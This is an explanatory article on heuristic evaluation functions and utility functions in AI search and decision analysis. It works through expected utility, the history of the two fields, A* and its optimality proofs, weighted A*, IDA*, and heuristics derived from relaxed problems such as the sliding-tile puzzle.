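# Heuristic evaluation functions and utility functions in search and decision-theoretic choice of action

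## Choosing an action by scoring the options

Heuristic evaluation functions and utility functions both assign numbers to options or their results so that a person or program can choose the option that scores best. A *heuristic evaluation function* is a computable score for an unfinished course of action, such as a half-planned journey or a chess position in the middle of a game. Programs use it because working out the true value would take too long. In artificial intelligence (AI), these functions guide *search*, which means generating possible courses of action step by step until one reaches a goal. A *utility function*, a tool from economics and statistics, gives a number to each possible result of an action. The numbers are chosen so that, between risky options, the person prefers the one with the higher probability-weighted average. *Decision analysis* uses utility functions and probabilities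 to help people with real decisions.

In both fields, an *agent* (anything that acts, such as a person, a robot or a program) generates some options, predicts where each one leads, scores the predicted outcomes and takes the option with the best score. Most of the mathematics in both fields is about what follows when an agent does this with a given score. Where the score comes from is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the score is for.

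### States, actions and outcomes

A program that plans a drive to an airport can serve as an example. A *state* describes the situation in enough detail to work out what can happen next; here it is the junction where the car is. An *action*, such as taking a particular road, changes one state into another. A *path* is a sequence of actions, and its *path cost* is the sum of their costs, measured here in minutes. A *goal* is a condition that a state either meets or fails, such as the car being at the airport. The *model* is the map, which records the actions available in each state and the result and cost of each.

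A program with a complete map could list every route, add up the minutes and pick the smallest total, but the number of routes grows too quickly. Three onward roads at each of twenty junctions make 3²⁰ routes, about 3.5 billion, and each further junction triples the number. On a real road map, many of these routes meet again, so a program can keep only the fastest way to each junction. This helps less in a puzzle or a game, where the number of states grows in much the same way. The program therefore has to choose which routes to extend before any of them is finished, and it needs a heuristic evaluation function to do this.

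So far we have assumed that every road takes exactly as long as the map shows. Heuristic search began with the same assumption. In *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty*, Bonet and Hansen describe the classical version as having a deterministic model, in which a solution is a sequence of actions leading from a start state to a goal state. But real roads can jam, so an action can have several possible results, and the agent needs a way to compare ranges of possible results. An *outcome* is everything about the result that the agent cares about, which for a driver might include the arrival time, the toll and whether the flight has left. A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability for each.

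Decision analysts usually use "probability" to mean a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), contrast this with the view of probability as a frequency in a long run of similar events. Someone who holds the frequency view will not assign a probability to a one-off event, such as the paper's example of the discovery of a room-temperature superconductor before 2000. A driver who must choose a road tonight still needs a probability, even though there is often no long run of similar evenings to count.

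If p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome, then the expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · U(o),

with the sum running over all the outcomes. The rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. A theorem, which a later section sets out, derives the rule from some conditions on consistent preference.

*Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, a 1977 paper by Feldman and Robert Sproull, assigns utilities to a standard puzzle of early AI, in which a hungry monkey must walk to a box, push it under some bananas, climb up and eat. Being fed is worth 200. Climbing lowers utility by 20, eating by 5, and walking by 1 for each unit of distance. Suppose also that walking and pushing together lower it by 30, and that giving up is worth 0. A plan that cannot fail then has a utility of 200 − 30 − 20 − 5 = 145.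 Now suppose that some boxes are cardboard and collapse under the monkey, and that the chance of this one being wooden is 0.8. If the box collapses, the monkey has walked, pushed and climbed but gets no bananas, so the utility is −30 − 20 = −50. The plan's expected utility is 0.8 × 145 + 0.2 × (−50) = 106.

Calculating expected utility lets a planner weigh a plan's cost against its reliability. In an example with four boxes in a room, one box gave the best plan when all four were equally likely to be wooden. Using a different box cost more, but became the better plan once that box's probability of being wooden exceeded the first box's by more than 0.11. Expected utility is an average over many executions of a plan, so choosing by it yields good strategies but doesn't guarantee a good outcome on any single execution.

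The *state value* is the expected utility of continuing from a state under a given way of acting. The definition has to include the way of acting because a chess position from which a master would win may be worth very little to a beginner.

### The objective and the estimate

A score can serve two purposes. It can represent what the agent, or the person the agent works for, wants. Such a score is the *objective*, and it may take the form of a goal, a path cost, a reward or a utility function. A score can also estimate how well an unfinished course of action will turn out according to a given objective, which is what a heuristic evaluation function does.

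In the route planner, minutes of travel are the objective. The straight-line distance to the airport is an estimate, or becomes one after a conversion. If no road allows more than 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers at most 2 kilometres a minute, so dividing the straight-line distance by 2 gives a number of minutes that no route can beat. The usual symbol for such an estimate is h(n), the estimated cheapest cost from state n to a goal. The true cheapest cost is h\*(n). Suppose that the driver can start out through either of two towns:

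| First town | Minutes to reach it | Straight line to airport | Estimate h | True remainder h\* | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millbridge | 12 | 24 km | 12 | 38 | 24 | 50 |
| Northgate | 15 | 40 km | 20 | 25 | 35 | 40 |

Millbridge is nearer to the airport, but the road from there winds over a hill, and the estimate ignores hills. Sending the car to Millbridge based on the estimate would waste ten minutes. If the program instead keeps searching before anyone drives, it will extend the Millbridge route first, and the route's estimated total will rise past 35 as the program counts the time the bends add. It will then return to Northgate and end with the 40-minute route. The bad estimate adds some computing time, but the program still finds the right answer. The A\* algorithm, the subject of the next section, works this way.

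Now suppose the fast road through Northgate has a toll, and the driver would gladly spend ten more minutes to avoid it. The program still returns the Northgate route. Every figure in its table is correct, and a longer search or a faster computer would return the same route. Enough computation can make up for a bad estimate, because an exhaustive search doesn't need one, but it can't show from the same map that the driver wants to avoid tolls.

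Travel planning was one of the first areas in which researchers tried to widen the objective. Sproull (1977), in *Strategy Construction using a Synthesis of Heuristic and Decision-Theoretic Methods*, built a program called PEGASUS that took a travel request, such as a journey from Stanford to the University of Rochester, and some information about the traveller's utility function, then searched for a good itinerary. His motivating question was how to choose between flying and driving when flying is faster and safer but costs more and is subject to delay. Travel time alone can't settle this, but a utility function over time, money, safety and delay can, and it also gives the change in price at which the choice would flip. Sproull pointed out that without a utility function, the programmer has to write rules for many combinations of goals and circumstances, and may have to rewrite many of them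 to add another option, such as trains.

The same search needs both a utility function and a heuristic evaluation function. In the monkey example, the objective is the utility of a complete plan. Feldman and Sproull scored a partial plan by adding the costs of its existing steps to an optimistic estimate of the rest, which might include only the cost of getting the monkey to the bananas and the 200 for being fed. The program uses this estimate to decide where to put its planning effort, without changing the value the monkey places on eating.

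The same formula can be an estimate in one task and the objective in another. Straight-line distance gives a driver an estimate of the distance by road, but it is very nearly the objective for someone laying a cable across an open field. In chess, the objective is checkmate, and a count of the pieces left on the board is an estimate of the chances of getting there. A player who simply collected pieces would be treating the estimate as the objective, and would lose some games despite having many pieces left.

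### What makes a score correct

Once someone has fixed the model and the goal, the estimate has a correct answer. It is h\*, and the definition can be written as a recursion:

h\*(n) = 0 if n is a goal, and otherwise h\*(n) = min over actions a of [ c(n, a) + h\*(n′) ],

where c(n, a) is the cost of taking action a in state n and n′ is the state that it leads to. On a small map a program can work backwards from the airport and fill in h\* for every junction, and then anyone can compare an estimate with it, junction by junction. Opinion doesn't enter. If two engineers with the same map disagree about h\*, at least one of them has made a mistake. State values have the same standing, given the probabilities, the utility function and the way of acting.

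It is much less clear what plays this part for an objective. The map doesn't show whether saving ten minutes is worth a toll. The natural candidate is the preferences of the person the agent serves, and decision theory gives this idea some support. If someone's preferences between lotteries are consistent in the required sense, a utility function that represents them exists. A utility function written down by an analyst can therefore be wrong about that person, and the person's choices can reveal the error. Raiffa (2002), one of the founders of the field, describes finding errors of this sort in his memoir, *Decision Analysis*. He spent the summer of 1964 at RAND, the American research institute, reviewing the methods in its reports, and found that analysts often gave too little attention to competing objectives and so optimised a misspecified function.

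But the parallel with h\* is only partial. A person's stated goal may capture only a fraction of what matters to him. Doyle and Thomason (1999), in *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory*, imagine a man called Aethelred who tells a planning expert that he wants to retire at 60. One of his reasons is worry about his health, which the stated goal leaves out. A good adviser, they write, might explore plans that start from the goal, but would also be quite willing to challenge the goal itself. The adviser can do this because he treats the stated goal as rough evidence about a wider set of preferences, whereas a route planner that takes "reach the airport in the fewest minutes" as given has no grounds for challenging it.

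Those wider preferences may also be inconsistent, and then the existence theorem doesn't apply. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, a 2025 article, starts from this difficulty: the axioms describe an informed and rational decision maker, but real ones are not necessarily rational, so one may ask what the point of decision analysis is. Raiffa's own life provides a mild example of unsettled preferences. In 1957, while he was at Columbia, Harvard offered him a post, and neither university was better on every count. He and his wife scored both against a list of ten objectives, and Harvard won easily. It is more plausible that they formed some of their preferences by working through the list than that they already had a complete utility function for universities.

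So an objective sometimes has to match a fact about a person, which an agent can learn only by asking or watching them. In other cases, writing down the objective partly means making up one's mind, and there is no equivalent of h\* to find.

### Where the two methods came from

Heuristic search dates from the early years of AI. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956), a RAND report, described a program for finding proofs of theorems in elementary symbolic logic. Stanford's library catalogues it as the first heuristic problem-solving program in AI. Numerical scoring of states became prominent a decade later with *Experiments with the Graph Traverser program* (Doran and Michie, 1966), which reported on search organised by state evaluation alone. Doran and Michie tested the method mostly on sliding-block puzzles, with a little elementary algebra to show that it was general. Pohl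 (1970) treated the heuristic function as an estimator that guides a search through a graph, which is still roughly how textbooks present it.

Decision analysis came out of wartime operations research and post-war statistics. Raiffa recalls working on submarine detection at the University of Michigan in the late 1940s, reading John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book on the theory of games, and then teaching Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory at Columbia. At Harvard Business School he met case studies full of conflicting objectives and of uncertainties on which nobody could collect a sample. He and his colleague Robert Schlaifer were already using experts' judgements as probabilities, but they found the format of statistical decision theory too cumbersome for these problems, so they dropped it and began to call themselves managerial economists. From 1964 he taught the subject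 as "decision analysis", a name that Ronald Howard of Stanford had adopted independently. Howard also came to the subject through a practical problem. According to INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, a participant in a seminar he gave for General Electric asked whether his methods could help with a decision about nuclear waste, and Howard said they could, then spent the night wondering how.

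Von Neumann was central to the development of both decision theory and the computer, but decision analysts and AI researchers still drifted apart. Henrion and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief among AI researchers that decision theory was hopelessly intractable and not expressive enough to represent human knowledge. The two groups also worked on different kinds of problems. Decision analysts typically had a short list of options and worked hard on how to value them, while people building planning programs faced an enormous space of possible plans and were often content to find one that worked. In 1977 Feldman and Sproull still described the fields as "competing paradigms".

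Horvitz, Breese and Henrion made the best-known case for joining AI and decision theory in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988). They argued that AI and the decision sciences had common roots and similar goals, and that two developments had made a reunion practical. Critics had exposed the limits of several of AI's methods of reasoning, and decision theorists had found representations that were more expressive and easier to compute with. The main ones were the belief network, a diagram of which uncertain quantities bear on which others, and the influence diagram, which adds decisions and preferences to it. Interest surged only in the five years before 1999, according to Haddawy's *Introduction to This Special Issue* (1999). Most of the early work was on diagnosis, where the options are few and the uncertainty is large. For planning and design, where there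 are too many options to list, Henrion and colleagues suggested that probabilities and preferences could guide the search itself.

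## Best-first search and what it guarantees

Best-first search is a family of methods that give each unfinished route a score, f, and always extend the route with the lowest score. Uniform-cost search, greedy search and A\* all run the same loop with different formulas for f. The theorems about them depend mostly on how the heuristic h can be wrong.

### The loop and its versions

To *expand* a state is to generate all of its successors, and the usual measure of search effort is the number of expansions. The program keeps an open list of states that it has reached but not expanded, and a closed list of states that it has expanded. For every state n on either list, it records g(n), the cost of the cheapest path to n found so far, and the state that comes before n on that path. At first the open list holds only the start. The program then repeats these steps:

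1. If the open list is empty, stop and report that there is no path.
2. Take the open state with the lowest f. If a goal ties with other states, take the goal.
3. If the state is a goal, stop and return the recorded path to it.
4. Otherwise, move the state to the closed list and generate its successors.
5. Put each new successor on the open list. If a successor is already on a list and the new path to it is cheaper, record the new path, and move the successor back to the open list if it was closed.

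*Uniform-cost search* sets f = g, ignoring the heuristic and expanding states in order of their cost from the start. *Greedy search* sets f = h and ignores the cost so far, as Doran and Michie's Graph Traverser did. A\* sets f = g + h, an estimate of the total cost of a route through n. *Weighted A\** uses f = g + wh with w > 1, and so favours states that look close to a goal. VanderBrug (1973), in *Properties of Heuristic Search Strategies*, credits A\* to Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) and places all these methods in a family that Pohl had studied, f = (1 − ω)g + ωh, where ω = 0 gives uniform-cost search, ω = ½ gives A\* and ω = 1 gives greedy search.

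A graph with four states is enough to show the differences. S is the start and G is the goal. The steps, all directed from left to right, cost S–A 1, S–B 4, A–B 2, B–G 5 and A–G 12. There are three complete paths: S–A–B–G costs 8, S–B–G costs 9 and S–A–G costs 13. Let h(S) = 7, h(A) = 6, h(B) = 4 and h(G) = 0. The true remaining costs are 8, 7, 5 and 0, so the first three estimates are each 1 too low. A\* runs like this:

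| State taken from the open list | Open list afterwards, with f = g + h |
|---|---|
| S | A: 1 + 6 = 7; B: 4 + 4 = 8 |
| A | B: 3 + 4 = 7; G: 13 + 0 = 13 |
| B | G: 8 + 0 = 8 |
| G | The program stops and returns S–A–B–G, at a cost of 8 |

After expanding A, the program already has a complete path to G, at a cost of 13. It keeps searching because it tests for the goal only when it removes a state from the open list. A program that stopped at the first complete path would return that path.

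Greedy search expands S, prefers B (h = 4) to A (h = 6), reaches G and returns S–B–G at a cost of 9. It makes two expansions where A\* makes three, and its path costs 1 more, but in general the extra path cost has no limit. If the step from B to G cost 500, greedy search would make the same two expansions and return a path costing 504, although S–A–G costs 13. On an infinite graph it may never return anything, because h can lead it down an endless path. According to VanderBrug's survey, this cannot happen if ω is below 1 and every step costs at least some fixed positive amount, because g then grows along the endless path until the search turns to another. Uniform-cost search returns a path costing 8 after the same three expansions as A\*, since the graph is too small for the heuristic to save any.

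### Why A\* returns a cheapest path

A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates, so that h(n) ≤ h\*(n) for every state n. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A\* returns a lowest-cost path when its heuristic is admissible. Holte and Zilles (2019), in *On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A\**, credit Edelkamp and colleagues (2005) with extending the result to other ways of combining step costs.

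Let C\* be the cost of a cheapest path from the start to a goal, and g\*(n) the cost of a cheapest path from the start to n. Assume that a path to a goal exists, that each state has finitely many successors and that every step costs at least some fixed δ > 0.

For any optimal path from the start to a goal, the open list always contains a state n′ on that path with g(n′) = g\*(n′) until the program stops. At the beginning, n′ is the start. Later, n′ is the state just after m, where m is the furthest state along the path that is closed with the correct value of g. When the program expanded m, it found an optimal path to n′, so g(n′) = g\*(n′). The state n′ can't be closed with this value, because m is the furthest such state, and if n′ was closed with a higher g, step 5 moved it back to the open list. So n′ is open.

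Since h doesn't overestimate,

f(n′) = g\*(n′) + h(n′) ≤ g\*(n′) + h\*(n′) = C\*.

Suppose that the program stops at a goal t when the best path it has found to t costs more than C\*. Since h(t) = 0, the score f(t) equals g(t), which is greater than C\*. But n′ was on the open list with a score of at most C\*, and the program always takes the node with the lowest score, so it would have taken n′ instead of t.

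The program stops. Any path with more than C\*/δ steps costs more than C\*, so the program never expands the state at its end while n′ is on the open list. Only finitely many paths have C\*/δ steps or fewer, and a state returns to the open list only when the program finds a strictly cheaper path to it.

The premises are that h is never negative, is zero at goals and never overestimates. The last premise is stronger than necessary, because the proof uses it only along one optimal path. Overestimates elsewhere don't prevent the program from finding an optimal path, and may save work by keeping it from searching a useless region.

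In the four-state graph, however, A lies on the only optimal path. Raising h(A) from 6 to 9, which is 2 above the true value, increases A's score to 10. The program expands S, then B with a score of 8, and then selects G from the open list because G's score of 9 is lower than A's. It returns the path of cost 9 without expanding A, and gives the user no sign that a better path exists.

### Consistency and repeated expansions

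A heuristic h is *consistent* if it is 0 at goals and never falls by more than the cost of a step, so h(n) ≤ c(n, n′) + h(n′) for every step from n to n′. Adding up this inequality along a least-cost path from n to a goal gives h(n) ≤ h\*(n), so every consistent heuristic is admissible.

An admissible heuristic can still be inconsistent. If h(A) = 7 and h(B) = 1, with h(S) still 7, no estimate is too high, but the estimate falls by 6 from A to B, a step that costs only 2. A\* expands S, which gives B a score of 4 + 1 = 5 and A a score of 1 + 7 = 8. It then expands B and finds a path to G that costs 9. When it expands A next, it finds a path to B that costs 3 instead of 4, so it has to reopen B and expand it again to find the path to G that costs 8. A program that never reopened a closed state would return the path that costs 9.

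With a consistent heuristic, A\* never has to reopen a state. Suppose that it is about to expand n after finding only a path that is too expensive, so that g(n) > g\*(n). By the same argument as before, applied to a cheapest path from the start to n, the open list contains a state n′ on that path with g(n′) = g\*(n′). Let k(n′, n) be the cheapest cost from n′ to n. Adding up the consistency inequality from n′ to n gives h(n′) ≤ k(n′, n) + h(n), and so

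f(n′) ≤ g\*(n′) + k(n′, n) + h(n) = g\*(n) + h(n) < g(n) + h(n) = f(n).

The program would therefore have taken n′ first. When it does expand a state, it has already found the cheapest path there.

*Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* (Korf, 1985) partly repairs inconsistent heuristics by replacing each state's score with the highest score so far on the path to it. Scores then never fall along a path, and an admissible heuristic stays admissible. Korf was writing about trees, where only one path leads to each state. When several paths lead to the same state, the repaired score also depends on the path, and the program may still expand the state more than once. In the example, B's first score rises from 5 to 7, which is below A's 8, so the program still expands B twice.

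Dechter and Pearl (1985) observe in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\** that almost all the admissible heuristics people invent are consistent, because people usually derive them by solving a simplified version of the problem, as the next section explains.

### Whether another algorithm could do less work

Dechter and Pearl asked whether another algorithm, given the same h, could find an optimal path with fewer expansions than A\*. They compared the states A\* expands with those expanded by algorithms that always return an optimal path when h is admissible. This test is demanding because A\* passes only if it never expands a state that another algorithm skips.

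A state is *surely expanded* if some path leads to it on which every state, including the last, has g + h < C\*. A\* has to expand all such states before it can stop. When h is consistent, every competing algorithm that always returns a cheapest path has to expand them too. In the airport example, Millbridge was 12 minutes from the start, its straight-line estimate was another 12 minutes, and the best route took 40. A program might return the 40-minute route without expanding Millbridge. If the map also had a straight, fast road from Millbridge to the airport, the best route would take 24 minutes. The program would still return the 40-minute route, because it never examines the roads out of Millbridge, so it doesn't always return a cheapest path.

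The general proof adds a new goal, reached from the skipped state n by a step with cost slightly greater than h(n). Because h is consistent, it doesn't overestimate anywhere on the enlarged graph, so the competing algorithm must still find the lowest-cost path in that graph. Only this part of the theorem requires h to be more than admissible.

The theorem does not determine whether A\* expands states that score exactly C\*. If some cheapest path has h < h\* at every state before the goal, as in the four-state graph with its original estimates, A\* reaches the goal without expanding any of them, so it expands no state that any competitor skips. In other cases the number of extra expansions depends on how A\* breaks ties, and the theorem guarantees only that some way of breaking them would match every competitor.

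Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, proves that the choice of tie-breaking rule can make an arbitrarily large difference to the number of states expanded, even with a consistent heuristic. Dechter and Pearl had thought the rule would affect few states. For every pair of rules among nine standard ones, there are problems on which the first expands fewer states by any chosen margin and others on which the second does. On a small grid with a corridor leading to the goal and a dead-end room, a program that prefers the lowest h makes 10 expansions if it breaks the remaining ties by taking the oldest state and 27 if it takes the newest. Swapping the grid's rows and columns swaps the two results. Giving h a weight slightly below 1 makes tie-breaking irrelevant, but the program must then expand all the states that a lucky choice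 would have skipped.

If h is admissible but inconsistent, A\* is no longer optimally efficient, and neither is any other algorithm. An inconsistent heuristic contains information that A\* doesn't use. For example, if h(A) = 7, h(B) = 1, and the step from A to B costs 2, the true cost from B must be at least 5, but A\* still uses the estimate of 1.

Dechter and Pearl constructed a graph on which an algorithm can exploit this. State J₁ has an estimate of 1 and a score of only 4, so A\* must expand it and then many of the states beyond it. State J₂ has an estimate of 20 and a step of cost 1 to J₁, so the true cost from J₁ must be at least 19. An algorithm that happens to expand J₂ can skip J₁ and everything beyond it, but it has then expanded one state that A\* never expands.

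If some optimal path has h < h\* at every state before the goal, any algorithm that skips a surely expanded state must expand some state that A\* avoids, so no algorithm can do best on every problem. Without that condition, a competitor can sometimes expand only a proper subset of the states that A\* expands. Dechter and Pearl describe such competitors as lucky rather than smart, since each exploits one particular graph.

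In the worst case, every deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many expansions, even if the heuristic is admissible and the algorithm doesn't have to return an optimal path. *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* (2019) shows how to construct a graph that causes this for any given algorithm. One state in the graph has a very large estimate, which would rule out most of a binary tree if it carried over to the tree. Whether it carries over depends on chains of steps that may contain an impassable link, and the algorithm has to follow a chain to find out.

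Holte and Zilles have since corrected the 1985 results in two places. The Millbridge argument depends on the competitor behaving identically on both maps, so the competitor must be deterministic and must learn about a state's successors only by expanding that state. They credit this point to Eckerle and colleagues (2017).

Holte and Zilles also found one of the theorems to be false. Dechter and Pearl had claimed that A\* is optimally efficient even with an inconsistent heuristic if its competitors must return a lowest-cost path whenever A\* does, even when h overestimates. Holte and Zilles describe an algorithm that meets this requirement but skips a state that A\* is certain to expand. The algorithm finds the lowest-cost path to the state, then raises the state's estimate to match the higher scores along that path. The claim holds if competitors must never return a higher-cost path than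 A\* does on any problem, which is a much stronger requirement.

### Bounds on the cost when the score overestimates

The cost of the path that best-first search returns can be bounded even when the heuristic overestimates. Dechter and Pearl give a bound for a wide range of scoring formulas f, under two conditions. First, f must equal the path cost on a complete path. Second, if one path to a state scores no worse than another, adding the same further steps to both must not reverse the order. Each complete path has a highest value of f along it. If M is the lowest of these maxima, best-first search returns a path that costs at most M.

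The proof resembles the one for A\*. On the path that attains M, there is always an open state with a score of at most M, so the program never selects a state that scores more than M. The goal at which it stops therefore scores at most M, and because that score is the cost of the path found, the path costs at most M.

In the run with h(A) = 9, the highest scores along the three complete paths are 10 for S–A–B–G, 9 for S–B–G and 13 for S–A–G. M is therefore 9, which equals the cost of the path A\* returned. For f = g + h, the result requires only that h be zero at goals. h may overestimate by any amount, although M then rises with the overestimate. The result gives no bound for greedy search, because greedy search's f is zero at every goal regardless of path cost.

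The bound for weighted A\* follows in two lines. Let w = 1 + ε and let h be admissible. At any state n on a cheapest path, with g(n) = g\*(n),

f(n) = g\*(n) + (1 + ε)h(n) ≤ g\*(n) + h\*(n) + εh\*(n) = C\* + εh\*(n) ≤ (1 + ε)C\*.

The highest score on this path is therefore at most (1 + ε)C\*, so M and the cost of the path that the program returns are too. With a weight of 1.1, the returned path costs at most 10 per cent more than the optimal path.

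The derivation also works for an unweighted heuristic that overestimates by at most a factor of 1 + ε. If the heuristic overestimates by at most a fixed amount Δ, the same argument gives a bound of C\* + Δ. Using these bounds requires knowing how far an inadmissible heuristic can overestimate, which is often hard to determine. Weighted A\* avoids this difficulty by starting with an admissible heuristic and multiplying it by a chosen factor.

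Pohl also proposed a weight on h that shrinks with depth, so that the search relies on the heuristic more at the start than near the end. His formula is f = g + h + ε(1 − d(n)/N)h, where d(n) is the depth of n and N is the depth of the shallowest optimal goal. Dechter and Pearl show that any factor that stays at or below 1 along an optimal path can replace (1 − d(n)/N) without changing the (1 + ε) guarantee.

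With the original estimates in the four-state graph, any weight above 1.5 makes the program expand B before A and return the path costing 9. At w = 2 the theorem guarantees only that the cost is at most 16. *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) describes a way to get a better guarantee from the open list. When the program stops, A is still open and has the lowest unweighted score on the list, 1 + 6 = 7. The optimum therefore can't be below 7, and the path found costs at most 9/7, or about 1.29, times the optimum. If time remains, the program can keep searching and replace its path whenever it finds a cheaper one, and this ratio falls as the search continues.

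Weighting usually makes a consistent heuristic inconsistent. Doubling the estimates gives 12 at A and 8 at B, so the estimate falls by 4 over a step that costs 2. The (1 + ε) bound still holds if the program does not reopen closed states, as *Anytime Heuristic Search* notes, but the path it returns may cost more than it would with reopening.

### How effort depends on accuracy

A better heuristic nearly always reduces the work A\* does. If one admissible heuristic is strictly higher than another at every state except the goals, then A\* with the higher one expands no state that A\* with the lower one skips. Higher estimates raise the estimated total cost of more states above C\*, and A\* never expands those states. Holte and Zilles attribute this result to Nilsson and show that it can fail when a path's cost isn't the sum of its step costs, for instance when a robot's path is scored by its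 narrowest corridor. With additive costs, it can fail if the two heuristics are equal at some non-goal states, because A\* with the higher one may then break a tie in favor of a state that A\* with the lower one skips. VanderBrug's counterexamples show that the result also fails for ω above ½, which is the range of weighted A\*.

How much work a given error causes depends on whether the error grows with the distance to the goal. Suppose that every step costs 1, every state offers three new moves, and the single goal is d steps from the start. Moves can be undone, but otherwise no two paths lead to the same state. A program that leaves the right path after k steps and goes j steps astray has taken k + j steps and still has d − k + j to go. If h is always too low by a proportion ε, the score of the stray state is

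(k + j) + (1 − ε)(d − k + j),

which is below d whenever j < ε(d − k)/(2 − ε). A\* has to expand every such state. With estimates 20 per cent too low and a goal 40 steps away, wrong turns at the start continue for 4 steps. With a goal 400 steps away they continue for 44 steps, which means more than 10²⁰ states.

If h is instead too low by a fixed amount c, the condition becomes j < c/2, which does not depend on the distance d. Each wrong turn therefore wastes the same small amount of work, and the total grows only in proportion to d.

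Pohl and Gaschnig obtained results of this kind in the 1970s. *Predicting the Performance of IDA\* using Conditional Distributions* (2014) summarises them as showing that search effort is exponential when the heuristic's relative error is constant and linear when its absolute error is constant. According to the paper, the results assume a constant branching factor, a single goal state and no *transpositions* (different paths leading to the same state).

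Transpositions are very common in planning problems, and Helmert and Röger (2008) show how much this matters in *How Good is Almost Perfect?* They calculated how many states A\* must expand in some standard test problems when the heuristic is max(h\*(n) − c, 0), which underestimates the true remaining cost by at most a small constant c. Their count is conservative because it includes only the states that score strictly below C\*.

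In one of these problems, Gripper, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With twenty balls, the shortest plan has 59 steps, and Helmert and Röger's formula gives about 243 million reachable states. With a perfect heuristic, and ties broken in favour of the lowest h, A\* would expand 59 states. If the heuristic is too low by 1, A\* must expand about 122 million. This is because the robot can carry the balls in any order, so half of the reachable states lie on some shortest plan, and an error of 1 puts nearly all of these below the cutoff. Once the error is 3 or more, A\* must expand almost every state and has no real advantage over a search without a heuristic.

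Other problems behave in the same way. When a lift has to take ten passengers from ten floors to the ground floor, the problem has 649,539 states, and A\* must expand 638,286 of them if the heuristic has an error of 4. Moving the top block of a fifteen-block tower to the bottom takes at least 103 million expansions with an error of 1.

These results describe worst cases, but they apply to every Gripper problem because the number of balls fully determines the problem. They also fit practice. Two of the best optimal planners of the time could solve no more than 8 of the 20 standard Gripper problems, while a planner that accepted any plan solved all 20 in milliseconds. Helmert and Röger concluded that refining the heuristic beyond a certain point is basically fruitless, and recommended changing other parts of the search. For example, a planner that recognised the balls as interchangeable could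 avoid most of the work, and the lower bounds wouldn't apply to it.

Real heuristics are much less accurate than h\* − c. Helmert and Mattmüller report in *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains* (2008) that the better general-purpose planning heuristics usually give estimates proportional to the true cost, while others can be too low by arbitrarily large factors. So even the better ones usually have an error proportional to the true cost, which is enough to make search effort exponential in the simple model without transpositions.

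Expansion counts also leave out the time needed to compute h. A heuristic that requires a second search at every state can take more time than it saves. *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates for the A\** (2018) shows this for searches of simplified problems.

### Memory limits and IDA\*

A\* keeps every state that it generates, and on a large problem it usually runs out of memory before it runs out of time. Korf's remedy was *iterative-deepening A\**, or IDA\*. It follows one path at a time, storing only that path, and turns back whenever g + h exceeds a threshold. The first threshold is the value of h at the start state. If the search finds no goal, it starts again with the threshold raised to the lowest score that exceeded the old one.

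On the four-state graph with the original estimates, the first threshold is 7. The program goes from S to A to B, each with a score of 7, and turns back at G, which scores 8. The other branches score 8 and 13, so the next threshold is 8, and on the second pass the program reaches G by the optimal path.

IDA\* returns a cheapest path if h is admissible, for much the same reason as A\*. Korf's theorem about its speed assumes that h has a constant relative error. The number of states then grows exponentially with depth, so most expansions happen in the last pass, and repeating the earlier passes increases the total by only a constant factor. On a tree with a consistent heuristic of this kind, IDA\* therefore needs about as many expansions as A\*.

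Korf tested both algorithms on 100 random positions of the Fifteen Puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle on a four-by-four grid. For h he used the sum of each tile's distance, in squares, from its proper place. IDA\* solved all 100, with a median time of 30 minutes on a computer of the period and an average solution length of 53 moves. A\* solved none because it ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 states. The Fifteen Puzzle suits IDA\* because it has few transpositions. In a problem like Gripper, where many paths lead to the same state, IDA\* explores that state again each time it reaches it, because it stores only its current path.

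## Deriving a heuristic from a simplified problem

The straight-line estimate in the airport example is the exact answer to an easier problem, in which the car can leave the road and cross any field at 120 kilometres an hour. A *relaxation* of a problem removes some of its rules, so that every step in the original is still possible at the same cost or less, and every goal is still a goal. The cost of the lowest-cost solution to the relaxed problem serves as the heuristic for the original.

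### Why the relaxed cost never overestimates

Any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, at the same cost or less. The cheapest relaxed solution therefore can't cost more than the cheapest real one, so the heuristic is admissible. Autere (2005), in *Extensions and Applications of the A\* Algorithm*, sets out a short proof that it is also consistent. Let h(n) be the exact relaxed cost from n to a goal, and suppose that the original problem has a step from n to n′ costing c(n, n′). The relaxed problem has a way from n to n′ that costs no more than this. Going that way, and then following the cheapest relaxed route from n′, costs at most c(n, n′) + h(n′). Since h(n) is the cost of the cheapest relaxed route from n,

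h(n) ≤ c(n, n′) + h(n′).

This is why Dechter and Pearl found that almost all the admissible heuristics people invent are consistent. The proof holds only if h is the exact cost of an optimal solution to the relaxed problem. If a program instead reports the cost of a suboptimal solution, h can overestimate the true cost.

The estimate is too low wherever the missing rules matter. In one of Autere's examples, A\* crosses a grid with three obstacles, using the distance on an empty grid as its heuristic. The search heads mostly towards the goal, but it expands many squares in front of each obstacle.

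### Two heuristics for the sliding-tile puzzle

The Eight Puzzle is a three-by-three version of the Fifteen Puzzle. A tile can move from one square to another if the two squares are adjacent and the second is empty. Here is a position with its goal, where the dash marks the empty square:

| Position | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 7 4 6 | 4 5 6 |
| 5 8 – | 7 8 – |

If we drop both conditions, a tile can go to any square in one move, even an occupied one. Each misplaced tile then needs exactly one move, so the heuristic is the number of misplaced tiles. Tiles 7, 4 and 5 are misplaced, which gives an estimate of 3.

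If we drop only the condition that the second square is empty, tiles can slide over one another but still move one square at a time. The number of moves each tile needs is the number of rows plus the number of columns it must cross to reach its proper place. The sum over all the tiles is the *Manhattan distance*, the heuristic that Korf used for the Fifteen Puzzle. Tiles 7 and 4 are each one square away and tile 5 is two squares away, so the estimate is 4.

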